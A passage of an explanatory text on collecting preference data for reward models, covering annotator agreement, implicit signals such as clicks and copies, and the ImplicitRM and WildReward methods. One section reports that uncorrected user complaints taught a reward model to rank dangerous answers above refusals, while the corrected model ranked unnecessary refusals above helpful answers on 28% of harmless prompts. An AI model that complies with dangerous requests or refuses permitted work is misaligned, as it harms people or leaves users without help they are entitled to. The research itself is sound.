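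The most labour-intensive check is to have people discuss their disagreements. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, but about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. Discussion can bring out a fact that someone missed, but it can also lead one person to give in to another, so 95% agreement does not mean that 95% of the choices were right. Holding the discussions before the main collection starts takes less work. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professional annotators rated batches of 200 pairs of videos and discussed their conflicts until agreement levelled off. The full dataset has 64,390 pairs.

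### What agreement figures measure

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the comparison was designed. Two people who choose at random between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With two equally common labels, 73% agreement gives κ = (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46. Weighted kappa, which is useful for graded preferences, penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

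The table includes three further sources. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) is a set of 1,331 pairs of legal answers. For *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of images. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculated agreement from the individual labels for two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref.

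| Source | Agreement | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 73% | Labellers against researchers, without ties |
| *LegalRewardBench* | About 80% | Double-blind check of 5% of the pairs |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | 83.8% | Only cases where both annotators chose an image |
| The same image pairs | κ = 0.49 | Ties count as a third label |
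| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Weighted κ = 0.268 | Individual labels, including strong disagreements |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Weighted κ = 0.389 | Individual labels, including strong disagreements |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | Weighted κ = 0.890 | After removal of outlying labels and wide splits |

The image study has two very different figures for the same judgments. The legal figure comes from only about 67 pairs, so its margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points. Unanimity among three people is a stricter standard than agreement between two, because when three people give yes-or-no answers and are not unanimous, one of the three pairings still agrees. The rise in unanimity from 61% to 75% in Multimodal RewardBench therefore corresponds to a rise in pairwise agreement from 74% to 83%.

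Filtering accounts for much of HelpSteer3's high kappa. Each pair had three to five annotators, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another. Suppose five people rate a pair −3, −2, +1, +2 and +2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The procedure keeps +1, +2 and +2, averages them and rounds to +2, labelling the second answer as better. Two people preferred the first answer, one of them strongly, but their ratings affect neither the label nor the kappa. Wang and colleagues also dropped any pair whose three remaining ratings differed by more than two points.

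HelpSteer2's kappa was 0.878 after similar filtering, compared with 0.389 in the table. Filtering accounts for only part of the gap, because the higher figure comes from direct comparisons of two answers and the lower one from differences between their separate ratings.

### Error and genuine disagreement

Zhang and colleagues argue that most outlying labels are not mistakes, which weakens the case for removing them. They looked for pairs in which annotators preferred different answers, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The remaining disagreements made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then examined samples by hand and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

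Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, unclear prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to only 14% and 24%. In one disagreement over length, a user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. In another case, the prompt was unclear. A user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, which could reasonably mean introducing itself as a server, as it did in one answer, or displaying a command prompt and waiting, as it did in the other.

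This is good evidence that disagreement is not just carelessness, but it does not show how much of it reflects real differences in preference. The researchers classified how the answers differed, not why annotators chose one over the other. Someone who preferred the shorter answer may also have missed a mistake in it. The researchers' classifications also agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Participants in the memory study often changed their minds within three days, so some disagreement between people is probably inconsistency rather than settled taste.

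Reward models handle these split cases badly. Zhang and colleagues trained models on HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, then compared their score gaps on pairs with different levels of annotator agreement. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, gave an average gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. The model treated sharply divided pairs more like clear wins than ties.

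Training on every annotator's label made the models less confident overall. On MultiPref, for example, the average probability that a Bradley–Terry model gave its preferred answer on agreed pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the gaps for split pairs remained similar to those for agreed pairs, probably because the model scores new answers by features such as detail, and a single score cannot show that half the readers like detail and half dislike it. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Its ability to tell split pairs from agreed ones was 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

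Majority labels discard even more information, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote both become one win. The reward model is then trained without the minority labels that would have kept the score gap small. Majority labels also don't record who dissented. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes each MultiPref pair as having labels from two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. When the vote is 3–1, the one dissenter may be an expert who spotted an error.

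### Testing and paying for care

If people can disagree for good reasons, a low agreement rate does not prove that an annotator is careless. This may be why Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by leaving out labels from workers who agreed with others less often. Their other attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate.

Hidden test questions are a more direct check on attention. *Reward Lightning* made 5% of the pairs test questions and discarded all the work of anyone who failed. But a test question needs a clear right answer, so passing one is weak evidence of how someone handles close comparisons.

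Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how much checking a company would need. They assume that an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If an expert labels the same pairs, the chance of agreement is

½ + ½ηc,

where *c* measures how strongly the annotator's and the expert's preferences align. Suppose that both have a 70% chance of preferring the same answer in every pair, which makes *c* equal to 0.16. A fully careful annotator would agree with the expert 58% of the time. One who was careful on only 80% of the pairs would agree 56.4% of the time, and it would take thousands of checks to tell the two apart reliably.

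Even an ideal test that used the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator on three of Liu and colleagues' four datasets. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is equivalent to checking 10% to 50% of a week's labels, and the company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling.

Liu and colleagues propose giving annotators some of the same pairs twice. The chance that the two labels match is ½ + ½η(1 − δ), where η measures how careful the annotator is (1 for a careful annotator) and δ is the chance that a careful annotator effectively guesses the second time. With δ at 0.1, the careful annotator matches 95% of the time and the less careful one 86%, so about a hundred repeats would separate them. This depends on careful people being consistent. If the participants in the memory study were all careful, their 68% match rate would put δ at 0.64, and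 the same test would need nearly 2,000 repeats. This estimate of δ is rough, since it comes from 75 comparisons and counts a switch to "about the same" as a mismatch. The test would also miss an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because their two labels would always match.

A company can base annotators' pay on the results of these checks, either with a fixed bonus for passing a threshold or in proportion to the agreement rate. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal contract in which the company sees quality directly. In their model, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the threshold bonus and 1/n with proportional pay, where *n* is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. These are mathematical results that assume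 an annotator who weighs pay against effort. In practice, paying people to agree with an expert could also encourage them to guess the expert's preferences instead of reporting their own.

### Weaknesses that remain

Annotators still favour polished answers when preference data is collected carefully. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs where one answer was correct and the other contained a deliberate error. The model trained on English labels preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on multilingual labels, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English labels had slightly higher agreement, but the two sets also differed in their prompts, languages and vendors, so the cause of the stronger length bias is unclear.

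Many annotators also cannot check expert work. Yasunaga and colleagues had experts examine answers that reached the correct final result on the knowledge and mathematics questions. The experts found flawed reasoning in 40% of them, which someone checking only the final result would have missed.

Labellers may not resemble users. In an optional survey answered by 21 of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. HelpSteer3 had thousands of annotators, but about three-quarters of those working on the general and science questions were in the United States or Britain.

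Even a representative annotator has to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. The memory study avoided this by having people judge answers to their own queries. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used their personal information 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When the model was told to use the information aggressively, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. An outsider would struggle to tell when a personal reference was unwelcome. These percentages do not describe everyday use because a language model selected the pairs with the largest memory-related differences.

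Annotators may ask a chatbot for the answer, in which case the developer is paying human rates for synthetic labels. Wang and colleagues banned the practice, and both of their vendors took steps to prevent it, but the paper does not report how often annotators broke the rule. The usual checks could miss it, because annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, give consistent answers to repeated pairs and supply fluent reasons. A hidden test question would reveal the problem only if the chatbot got it wrong.

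## What acceptance, retries and abandonment reveal

Users of a deployed product judge answers to their own questions, but most never say what they think. The developer usually sees only what they do next, such as copying the answer, asking for another or closing the window. The obvious interpretation of each action is sometimes wrong.

### Clicks and abandonment in web search

Search engineers faced this problem first. They usually counted a click on a result as success and abandonment (leaving without a click) as failure. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) questioned whether abandonment always meant failure. They used the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page itself satisfies the user, such as when someone searches for the dollar's value in pounds and reads it there.

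The researchers sampled Google queries that were not followed by a click or another query within 24 hours, and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. The share of queries for which it could have ranged from 19.0% in Japan to 31.8% in the United States on desktop, and from 32.3% to 54.8% on phones, perhaps because people on phones more often want something simple like a weather report. These figures are upper bounds because they assume an ideal page. Among the queries that such a page could have satisfied, the researchers judged that the real page had clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of desktop cases and 70% of phone cases. They could not ask the users, so all these judgments are guesses about what people wanted.

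Microsoft has newer and better evidence. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges watched video recordings of search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded.

| What the user did | Queries | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a result | 5,009 | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Abandoned the query | 1,895 | 53.2% | 46.8% |

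A click was strong evidence of success, but after abandonment, success and failure were about equally likely. The sample deliberately over-represents difficult sessions, so the percentages would differ in ordinary traffic. The judges inferred success from users' behaviour without asking the users.

Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to tell good abandonment from bad. A long stay on the page could mean the user was reading the answer or struggling to find it, so the model combines several clues. Time on the page counts towards success if the user scrolled little and did not rephrase the query in a way that suggests difficulty. On abandoned queries, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.68. Guessing would give 0.5, and an older rule for abandonment scored 0.45.

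Across all queries, the model scored 0.75. By the counts in the table, a crude rule that treats clicks as successes and abandonments as failures would score 0.78. The paper excludes that rule as a baseline because it cannot separate good from bad within either group, and the model is useful mainly for making that distinction. In one experiment, a new ranking model raised clicks, which would have looked like a clear improvement to a team watching only clicks. But it also lowered predicted good abandonment, and overall success did not change significantly.

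*Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) notes that people also abandon searches because they are interrupted or had no particular goal. Abandonment is probably even harder to interpret with chatbots, because a chatbot usually puts the whole answer on the screen, so a satisfied user often has nothing left to click.

### Ratings and reactions

Users give ratings, such as a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji, to express an opinion, but a rating attached to one answer may not show whether the user liked that answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart emoji in Meta's chatbot. Users attach it to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, most commonly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. They also often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a heart on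 a farewell message is poor evidence that the message was well written.

Ratings can also come too early. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) point out in *Constraining Participation* that ChatGPT's interface did not let users change a rating after submitting it, so a convincing wrong answer would keep its thumbs-up even after the user discovered the mistake. Users also seldom react warmly to refusals, even appropriate ones. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, and filtering its training data with a safety classifier barely helped.

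To see whether ratings reflect lasting satisfaction, Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active in their second week. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These differences are modest, since 8% higher odds would raise a 50% chance of staying only to 51.9%. People may also stay with a product because it is pleasant or free, whether or not its answers are right.

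Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests, so the model predicts hearts well. This doesn't show that hearts measure quality, and Han and colleagues warn that the score mainly captures a positive tone if a developer uses it alone.

### Copying, accepting and keeping

Copying takes no extra effort from someone who wants to use the answer, so logging presses of the copy button avoids some of the problems with ratings. A copy suggests that the answer was useful, though a user might also copy a faulty script into a second chatbot to ask what is wrong with it. Many good answers need no copying, such as an explanation that the user reads and understands.

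Code editors have a similar signal. The assistant shows a suggestion in the file, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a cancellation only when the developer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. Developers who keep typing have ignored the suggestion, which is weaker evidence of frustration than cancelling it.

A developer may accept incorrect code, such as a 20-line function with three bad lines, because fixing those lines is quicker than writing the other 17. Developers can also reject suggestions that helped them. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion that reminds a developer of a forgotten function but supplies the wrong arguments. It also cites earlier work in which optimising for acceptance produced shorter and typically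 less useful suggestions.

Some people type a suggestion out by hand. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students, calls this a slow accept. In 53 of 71 slow accepts, the student finished typing the suggestion and immediately changed it. The student pressed Tab partway through in only 10, so a log of Tab presses would miss most of these acceptances.

Acceptance also depends on the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions were more likely to accept new ones. If one developer accepts 60% of suggestions and another accepts 10%, an acceptance from the second is better evidence that the suggestion was unusually good.

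Checking whether accepted code survives catches some of the mistakes. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub's assistant Copilot, checked accepted suggestions after 30 seconds and two, five and ten minutes. It counted both unchanged suggestions and those changed by less than a third, since a long suggestion may be useful even if it needs a few edits. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, studied an assistant for writing IT automation scripts. They counted a suggestion as strongly accepted if the user changed less than half of it and left the critical parts alone, and 49.1% of suggestions met this standard.

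These rates are hard to compare between products because an edit that changed 40% of a suggestion could pass the Lightspeed test and fail the Copilot one. Survival can also mislead, since a bug may appear after the last check, and a developer may delete good code because the plan has changed.

### Regenerating and rephrasing

When a user presses "regenerate", the log records a second answer to the same prompt. The two answers are nearly a preference pair, but a retry doesn't always mean the first answer was bad. Someone looking for a cat's name may press the button five times out of curiosity. The last answer isn't necessarily the best, because the user may have given up.

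In 2023, ChatGPT asked users whether a regenerated answer was better, worse or the same, as Cooper and Zafiroglu describe. This question reduces the ambiguity of a retry by turning it into a comparison of the two answers, but only when the user replies.

Two similar prompts in a row usually suggest that the user is rephrasing because the first answer missed the point. But a user who asks about hotels in Paris and then about hotels near the Louvre may be building on a useful first answer. Counting shared words cannot separate these cases, so Hwang and colleagues used the meaning of successive queries to look for signs that users were struggling. Chatbot users sometimes explain the problem in their next message, which is easier to interpret than a retry with no explanation.

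### Silence and the chance of reacting

Most answers get no reaction, and a developer who trains on user signals has to decide how to treat those answers. Han and colleagues labelled an answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, so an answer the user liked but didn't heart got the same label as one the user disliked.

This would do less harm if satisfied users reacted equally often to every answer. If 5% of satisfied users copied each answer, one that pleased 80% of users would have a copy rate of 4%, and one that pleased 40% would have a copy rate of 2%. Both rates would be far too low, but they would still rank the answers correctly. In practice, feedback propensity, the chance that a user acts on an answer, varies with the task. People often copy facts into a document but rarely copy a friendly conversation.

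The table shows an invented example with 100 answers of each kind.

| | Factual questions | Open chat |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 70 | 80 |
| Share of satisfied users who copy | 60% | 5% |
| Answers copied | 42 | 4 |
| Liked but not copied | 28 | 76 |
| Disliked | 30 | 20 |
| Share of uncopied answers that users liked | 28 of 58 (48%) | 76 of 96 (79%) |

If copying is the measure of quality, factual answers look about ten times better than open-chat answers, even though open chat pleases more people. Treating every uncopied answer as disliked would be wrong about half the time for factual questions and about 80% of the time for open chat.

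Copying is a misleading signal when two answers to the same prompt differ in how likely satisfied users are to copy them. Differences in copy rates between tasks would not harm the policy by themselves, because training compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks how to apologise to a sister. A ready-made message satisfies 60% of users, and 60% of those copy it, so the copy rate is 36%. Thoughtful advice satisfies 80%, but only 5% of those copy it, so the copy rate is 4%. A reward model trained on copies would score the message much higher, and the policy would learn to write messages.

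Search data has a related bias, because users are more likely to notice and click results near the top. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the chance of observing it. The same correction would work in the copying example if the developer knew how likely a satisfied user was to copy each type of response. The 42 factual copies divided by 0.6 give 70 satisfied users, and the 4 chat copies divided by 0.05 give 80. But each chat copy then counts as 20 users, so one copy more or fewer would change the estimate from 80 to 100 or 60.

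Finding the propensities is even harder. A search engine can estimate the effect of position by occasionally shuffling its results, but a chatbot developer has no equivalent way to make people want to copy a friendly conversation.

### ImplicitRM

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to learn the propensities and the preferences together from the log. (This team is not the one behind HelpSteer3, but it overlaps with the one behind SelectiveRM.) Their method, ImplicitRM, starts from the equation

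observed feedback = preference × action.

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not. Action is 1 if the user is inclined to give feedback and 0 if not. Every answer therefore belongs to one of four groups, and the log records a copy only when both terms are 1. The last two columns give the size of each group in the copying example.

| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to act | Copy in the log | Factual questions | Open chat |
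|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 42% | 4% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 18% | 1% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 28% | 76% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 12% | 19% |

These sizes follow from assuming, as ImplicitRM does, that for a given prompt and answer, whether a user likes the answer is independent of whether they are inclined to act.

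Two small neural networks read a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. One estimates *p*, the chance that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates *t*, the chance that the user is inclined to act. A copied answer must be positive and active. An uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three groups, and Bayes' rule gives their probabilities:

negative and active = (1 − p)t / (1 − pt)

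positive and passive = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

negative and passive = (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

The denominator is the chance of seeing no copy. The paper also adds a small constant to each numerator and three times that constant to the denominator. For an uncopied factual answer, with p = 0.7 and t = 0.6, the three probabilities are 31%, 48% and 21%.

ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as partial labels. Let *w* be the probability that the user liked the answer, which is 1 for a copied answer and the positive-and-passive probability for an uncopied one. Let *v* be the probability that the user was inclined to act, which is 1 for a copied answer and the negative-and-active probability for an uncopied one. The networks then minimise the averages of two losses:

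preference loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

action loss = −v log t − (1 − v) log(1 − t).

An uncopied factual answer therefore counts as 48% liked and 52% disliked, whereas a simpler method would count it as 100% disliked. At each training step, ImplicitRM calculates *w* and *v* from the current estimates and holds them fixed while it updates both networks. The losses come from a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded feedback, where a copy has probability pt and no copy has probability 1 − pt.

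Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would calculate from the users' true preferences. In the factual example, the average of *w* is 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.48, or 0.70, which is the true satisfaction rate.

### Two explanations for the same copy rate

The proof's condition is hard to meet, because the log determines only the product of *p* and *t*. If 60% of users were satisfied and 70% of those copied, the copy rate would be 42%. An uncopied answer would then have a 31% chance of having satisfied the user, and the average of *w* would be 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.31, or 0.60. ImplicitRM would therefore keep an initial estimate of 60% satisfaction, just as it would keep one of 70%. Any pair of rates that multiply to 0.42 fits the log equally well, including 42% satisfaction with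 every satisfied user copying and 100% satisfaction with 42% copying.

More copies would only make the 42% estimate more precise. The formulas also treat *p* and *t* the same way, so swapping them doesn't change the fit. In the paper's experiments, the two networks have the same design and take the same input. These networks may learn some ways of dividing the copy rate more easily than others, but that isn't evidence that those divisions are correct.

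A developer therefore has to add an assumption or collect other data. For example, the developer could assume that propensity depends only on the type of task, while preference also depends on the content of the answer. This assumption fails in the apology example, where two answers to the same request had very different copy rates among satisfied users.

A direct check is to have people judge a sample of uncopied answers. Out of 100 uncopied factual answers, the judges should like about 48 if satisfaction is 70%, but only about 31 if it is 60%. A sample of this size would usually distinguish the two explanations, provided the judges' opinions matched the users'. Microsoft's judges labeled abandoned searches in this way.

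### Tests on simulated feedback

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the same three datasets used to test SelectiveRM. They split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked, then hid some of the liked labels to imitate users who stay silent, so the test included no real user actions such as copying a response.

The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model's predictions explain.

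| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best rival method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM improves substantially on treating silence as dislike, and leads the best rival by 0.03 to 0.05. A rival designed for noisy labels had a lower mean absolute error than ImplicitRM on two of the three datasets. ImplicitRM helped most when feedback was rare. On UltraFeedback, its lead over treating silence as dislike was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers had visible feedback, and about 0.10 when 90% did.

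Policies trained on ImplicitRM's rewards were also safer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 92.6% of the HarmBench answers as safe, compared with 90.6% for the best competing method and 83.8% when the reward model was trained to count missing feedback as dislike.

The simulation omits the differences between tasks that motivated the method. It sets the chance of acting at 1 for liked answers and 0.5 for disliked ones, then hides or restores feedback at random until the chosen share of liked answers has visible feedback. Acting on a disliked answer does not change the log, because the observed feedback is 0 either way. Every liked answer in the log therefore has the same propensity, whatever the task, whereas in the copying example the propensity would be 60% for factual questions and 5% for open chat.

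These results are good evidence that ImplicitRM can handle silence from satisfied users, but they do not show that it can correct for differences between tasks. Wang and colleagues report that freezing the action network lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.311 to 0.219, and conclude that propensities vary between answers. But the simulation gave all liked answers the same propensity, so R² may have fallen because the frozen network had the wrong overall propensity.

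### People missing from the logs

Some users never give feedback, sometimes because they don't know they can. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 78 who explained why they had never given feedback through the interface, 34.6% said they were unaware of the option. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The survey cannot show what share of all users give ratings, because the researchers aimed to recruit people who had.

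People who rate often can also outweigh everyone else. If one person rates 50 answers and 50 people rate one each, the first person supplies half the labels. A developer can limit this by capping each user's labels, but this won't recover the opinions of people who never rate.

Users who refuse to share their data are missing altogether. All 10,696 people in the Lightspeed study had agreed to share theirs, so engineers whose employers forbid it would not appear. Chatbot users who opt out of training withhold their whole conversations, and they may be more likely to ask about private matters. Inverse propensity weighting cannot correct for these absences, because it divides by each user's chance of appearing in the data, which is zero for anyone who refuses to share.

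People who stop using the product do not appear in later logs. Sahoo and colleagues found that 44.8% of Lightspeed users came back the day after they first used it, and 13.7% were active on day 30. The later data therefore come mostly from people who found the assistant worth keeping or needed it for work. To learn why the others stopped, a developer would have to contact them or recruit similar people for offline comparisons.

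## Reading preferences from what users write next

When a user replies "I asked for Python, not C++", the developer learns that the answer failed and why, which is more than they learn when a user copies the answer or leaves. But a reward model trains on labels, so someone has to read each reply and judge how satisfied the user was. Developers usually have a language model do this because there are millions of conversations to label.

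In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on follow-up messages from WildChat. They first had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 of these messages, and it labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a sample the researchers read themselves, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Most answers therefore get no usable reply, and this data, like copy logs, misses satisfied users who simply leave.

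These rates depend on what counts as feedback. Peng and colleagues told the model to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly expressed approval or disapproval. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used a broader definition that included rephrasing a request or asking for something the answer had left out. A request to label the axis of a chart is a complaint under their definition but could easily be neutral under the stricter one. They labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them.

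### From a message to a label

For the training data, Peng and colleagues used five levels of satisfaction, again assigned by gpt-oss-120b.

| Level | Example | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, this is useless" | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++" | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "OK, next question" | Dropped |
| Positive engagement | "Great, would this work for drones too?" | 3 |
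| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, that fixed it" | 4 |

Before dropping the neutral messages, the researchers tried to recover some from users who were satisfied but hadn't said so. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and the two were similar in meaning. This added about 12,310 positive labels, a 29% increase. They checked 20 cases and 18 supported the assumption, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. They also corrected some complaints about refusals. The final dataset has about 186,000 examples, each with a conversation, an answer and a label.

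Positive labels are much more common in this dataset than in the first sample, where negative messages outnumbered positive ones 17 to 1. If 12,310 labels were a 29% increase, the dataset has about 55,000 positive labels, or nearly three in ten. The labelling instructions probably explain the difference. When a message was unclear, they allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer and mark a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. These labels are synthetic preferences because they record the model's opinion, not the user's. Peng and colleagues do not report how many there are.

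### Scoring one answer at a time

Each example has only one answer, so there is no pair to put into the Bradley–Terry formula. Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression, which splits the label *y* into three yes-or-no questions: is it above 1, above 2 and above 3? The reward model gives a probability P(y > k) for each question, and training minimises

loss = −Σ [I(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], summed over k = 1, 2, 3.

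Here I(y > k) is 1 if the label is above *k* and 0 otherwise. The answer's score is

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

Suppose the user corrected an error, so the label is 2, and the reward model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The right answers to the three questions are yes, no and no, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9, or 0.72. The score is 2.4, a little higher than the label.

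The score is the expected label under the model's predicted probabilities, so it always lies between 1 and 4. Because this scale is fixed, unlike that of a Bradley–Terry score, a developer can compare scores across prompts and set a single threshold for unacceptable answers. The score treats the four levels as evenly spaced because it gives all three probabilities equal weight, although the loss doesn't require even spacing.

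Peng and colleagues tested comparisons across prompts on 948 WildChat answers they had kept out of training. Their model, WildReward, was much better than reward models trained on pairs at separating the answers users liked from those they disliked. But WildReward had an advantage in this test, since its training labels came from the same website as the test labels and almost the same labelling process.

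### Complaints about refusals

Users often complain when a model refuses a dangerous request, even though the refusal is correct. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such complaints among the negative labels and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. Complaints about refusals of harmless requests kept their negative labels.

The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter WildReward again without this step and tested both versions on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. Without the step, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on dangerous prompts, where the refusal is the better answer, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer is better.

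The reward model without the correction scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to rank dangerous answers above refusals. A model that always ranks an answer above a refusal would get every harmless prompt right, so the uncorrected model's 97.0% on those prompts doesn't show that it is the better model. The corrected model errs in the other direction, ranking an unnecessary refusal above an answer on 28% of harmless prompts.

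Random errors at a rate of 0.3% would have had almost no effect, but these 572 errors all concerned the same kind of answer and biased the labels in the same direction. Refusals are also rare in WildChat, where Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of sampled answers, so there were probably few correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

An ordinary quality check could easily miss this problem. Peng and colleagues inspected 100 examples from their dataset and saw little noise, but a random sample of that size would contain none of the 572 errors about three times in four. A developer would have to check refusals separately to find these errors.

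The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Leaving out the recovered positive labels, which have no obvious connection with refusals, also lowered accuracy on dangerous prompts, from 90.4% to 68.3%. This suggests that safety results can vary a lot with small changes to the training data, or perhaps between training runs.

Praise can also mislead a reward model into favoring compliance with inappropriate requests. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic on average than random prompts. When they read some of these conversations, they saw users praising the model for complying with inappropriate requests. WildReward's correction covers only negative labels, so it would leave this praise in the data.

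### How WildReward compares

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventionally trained reward models, mostly from 2024. The table shows the accuracy of WildReward's 8-billion-parameter version and of the best of the eight on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | WildReward | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard level | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
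| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward did best on the hard level of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose the factual answer despite misleading differences in style and length. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. That is plausible, but WildReward is also built on Qwen3, a newer language model than most of its rivals use. The researchers did not train a conventional reward model on Qwen3 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the users' messages.

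Their test of user diversity is better controlled. They built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the reward model trained on more users was consistently more accurate. More users probably also meant more varied prompts, so the benefit may not come entirely from having more opinions.

WildReward was also useful for training a policy. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the answers WildReward scored highest and lowest became a preference pair for DPO. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an older reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers. With answers saved from the original policy, the average reached only 58.6, so fresh answers made a large difference, as they did in the early summarisation experiment.

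### Does it help to know why the user complained?

A label from 1 to 4 shows that a user was unhappy but not why. Researchers disagree about how much a developer loses by discarding the reason.

Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing answers that users had complained about. GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements for each, one from the original prompt alone and one after also seeing the old answer and the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, separately on each set of replacements. They tested the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat conversations.

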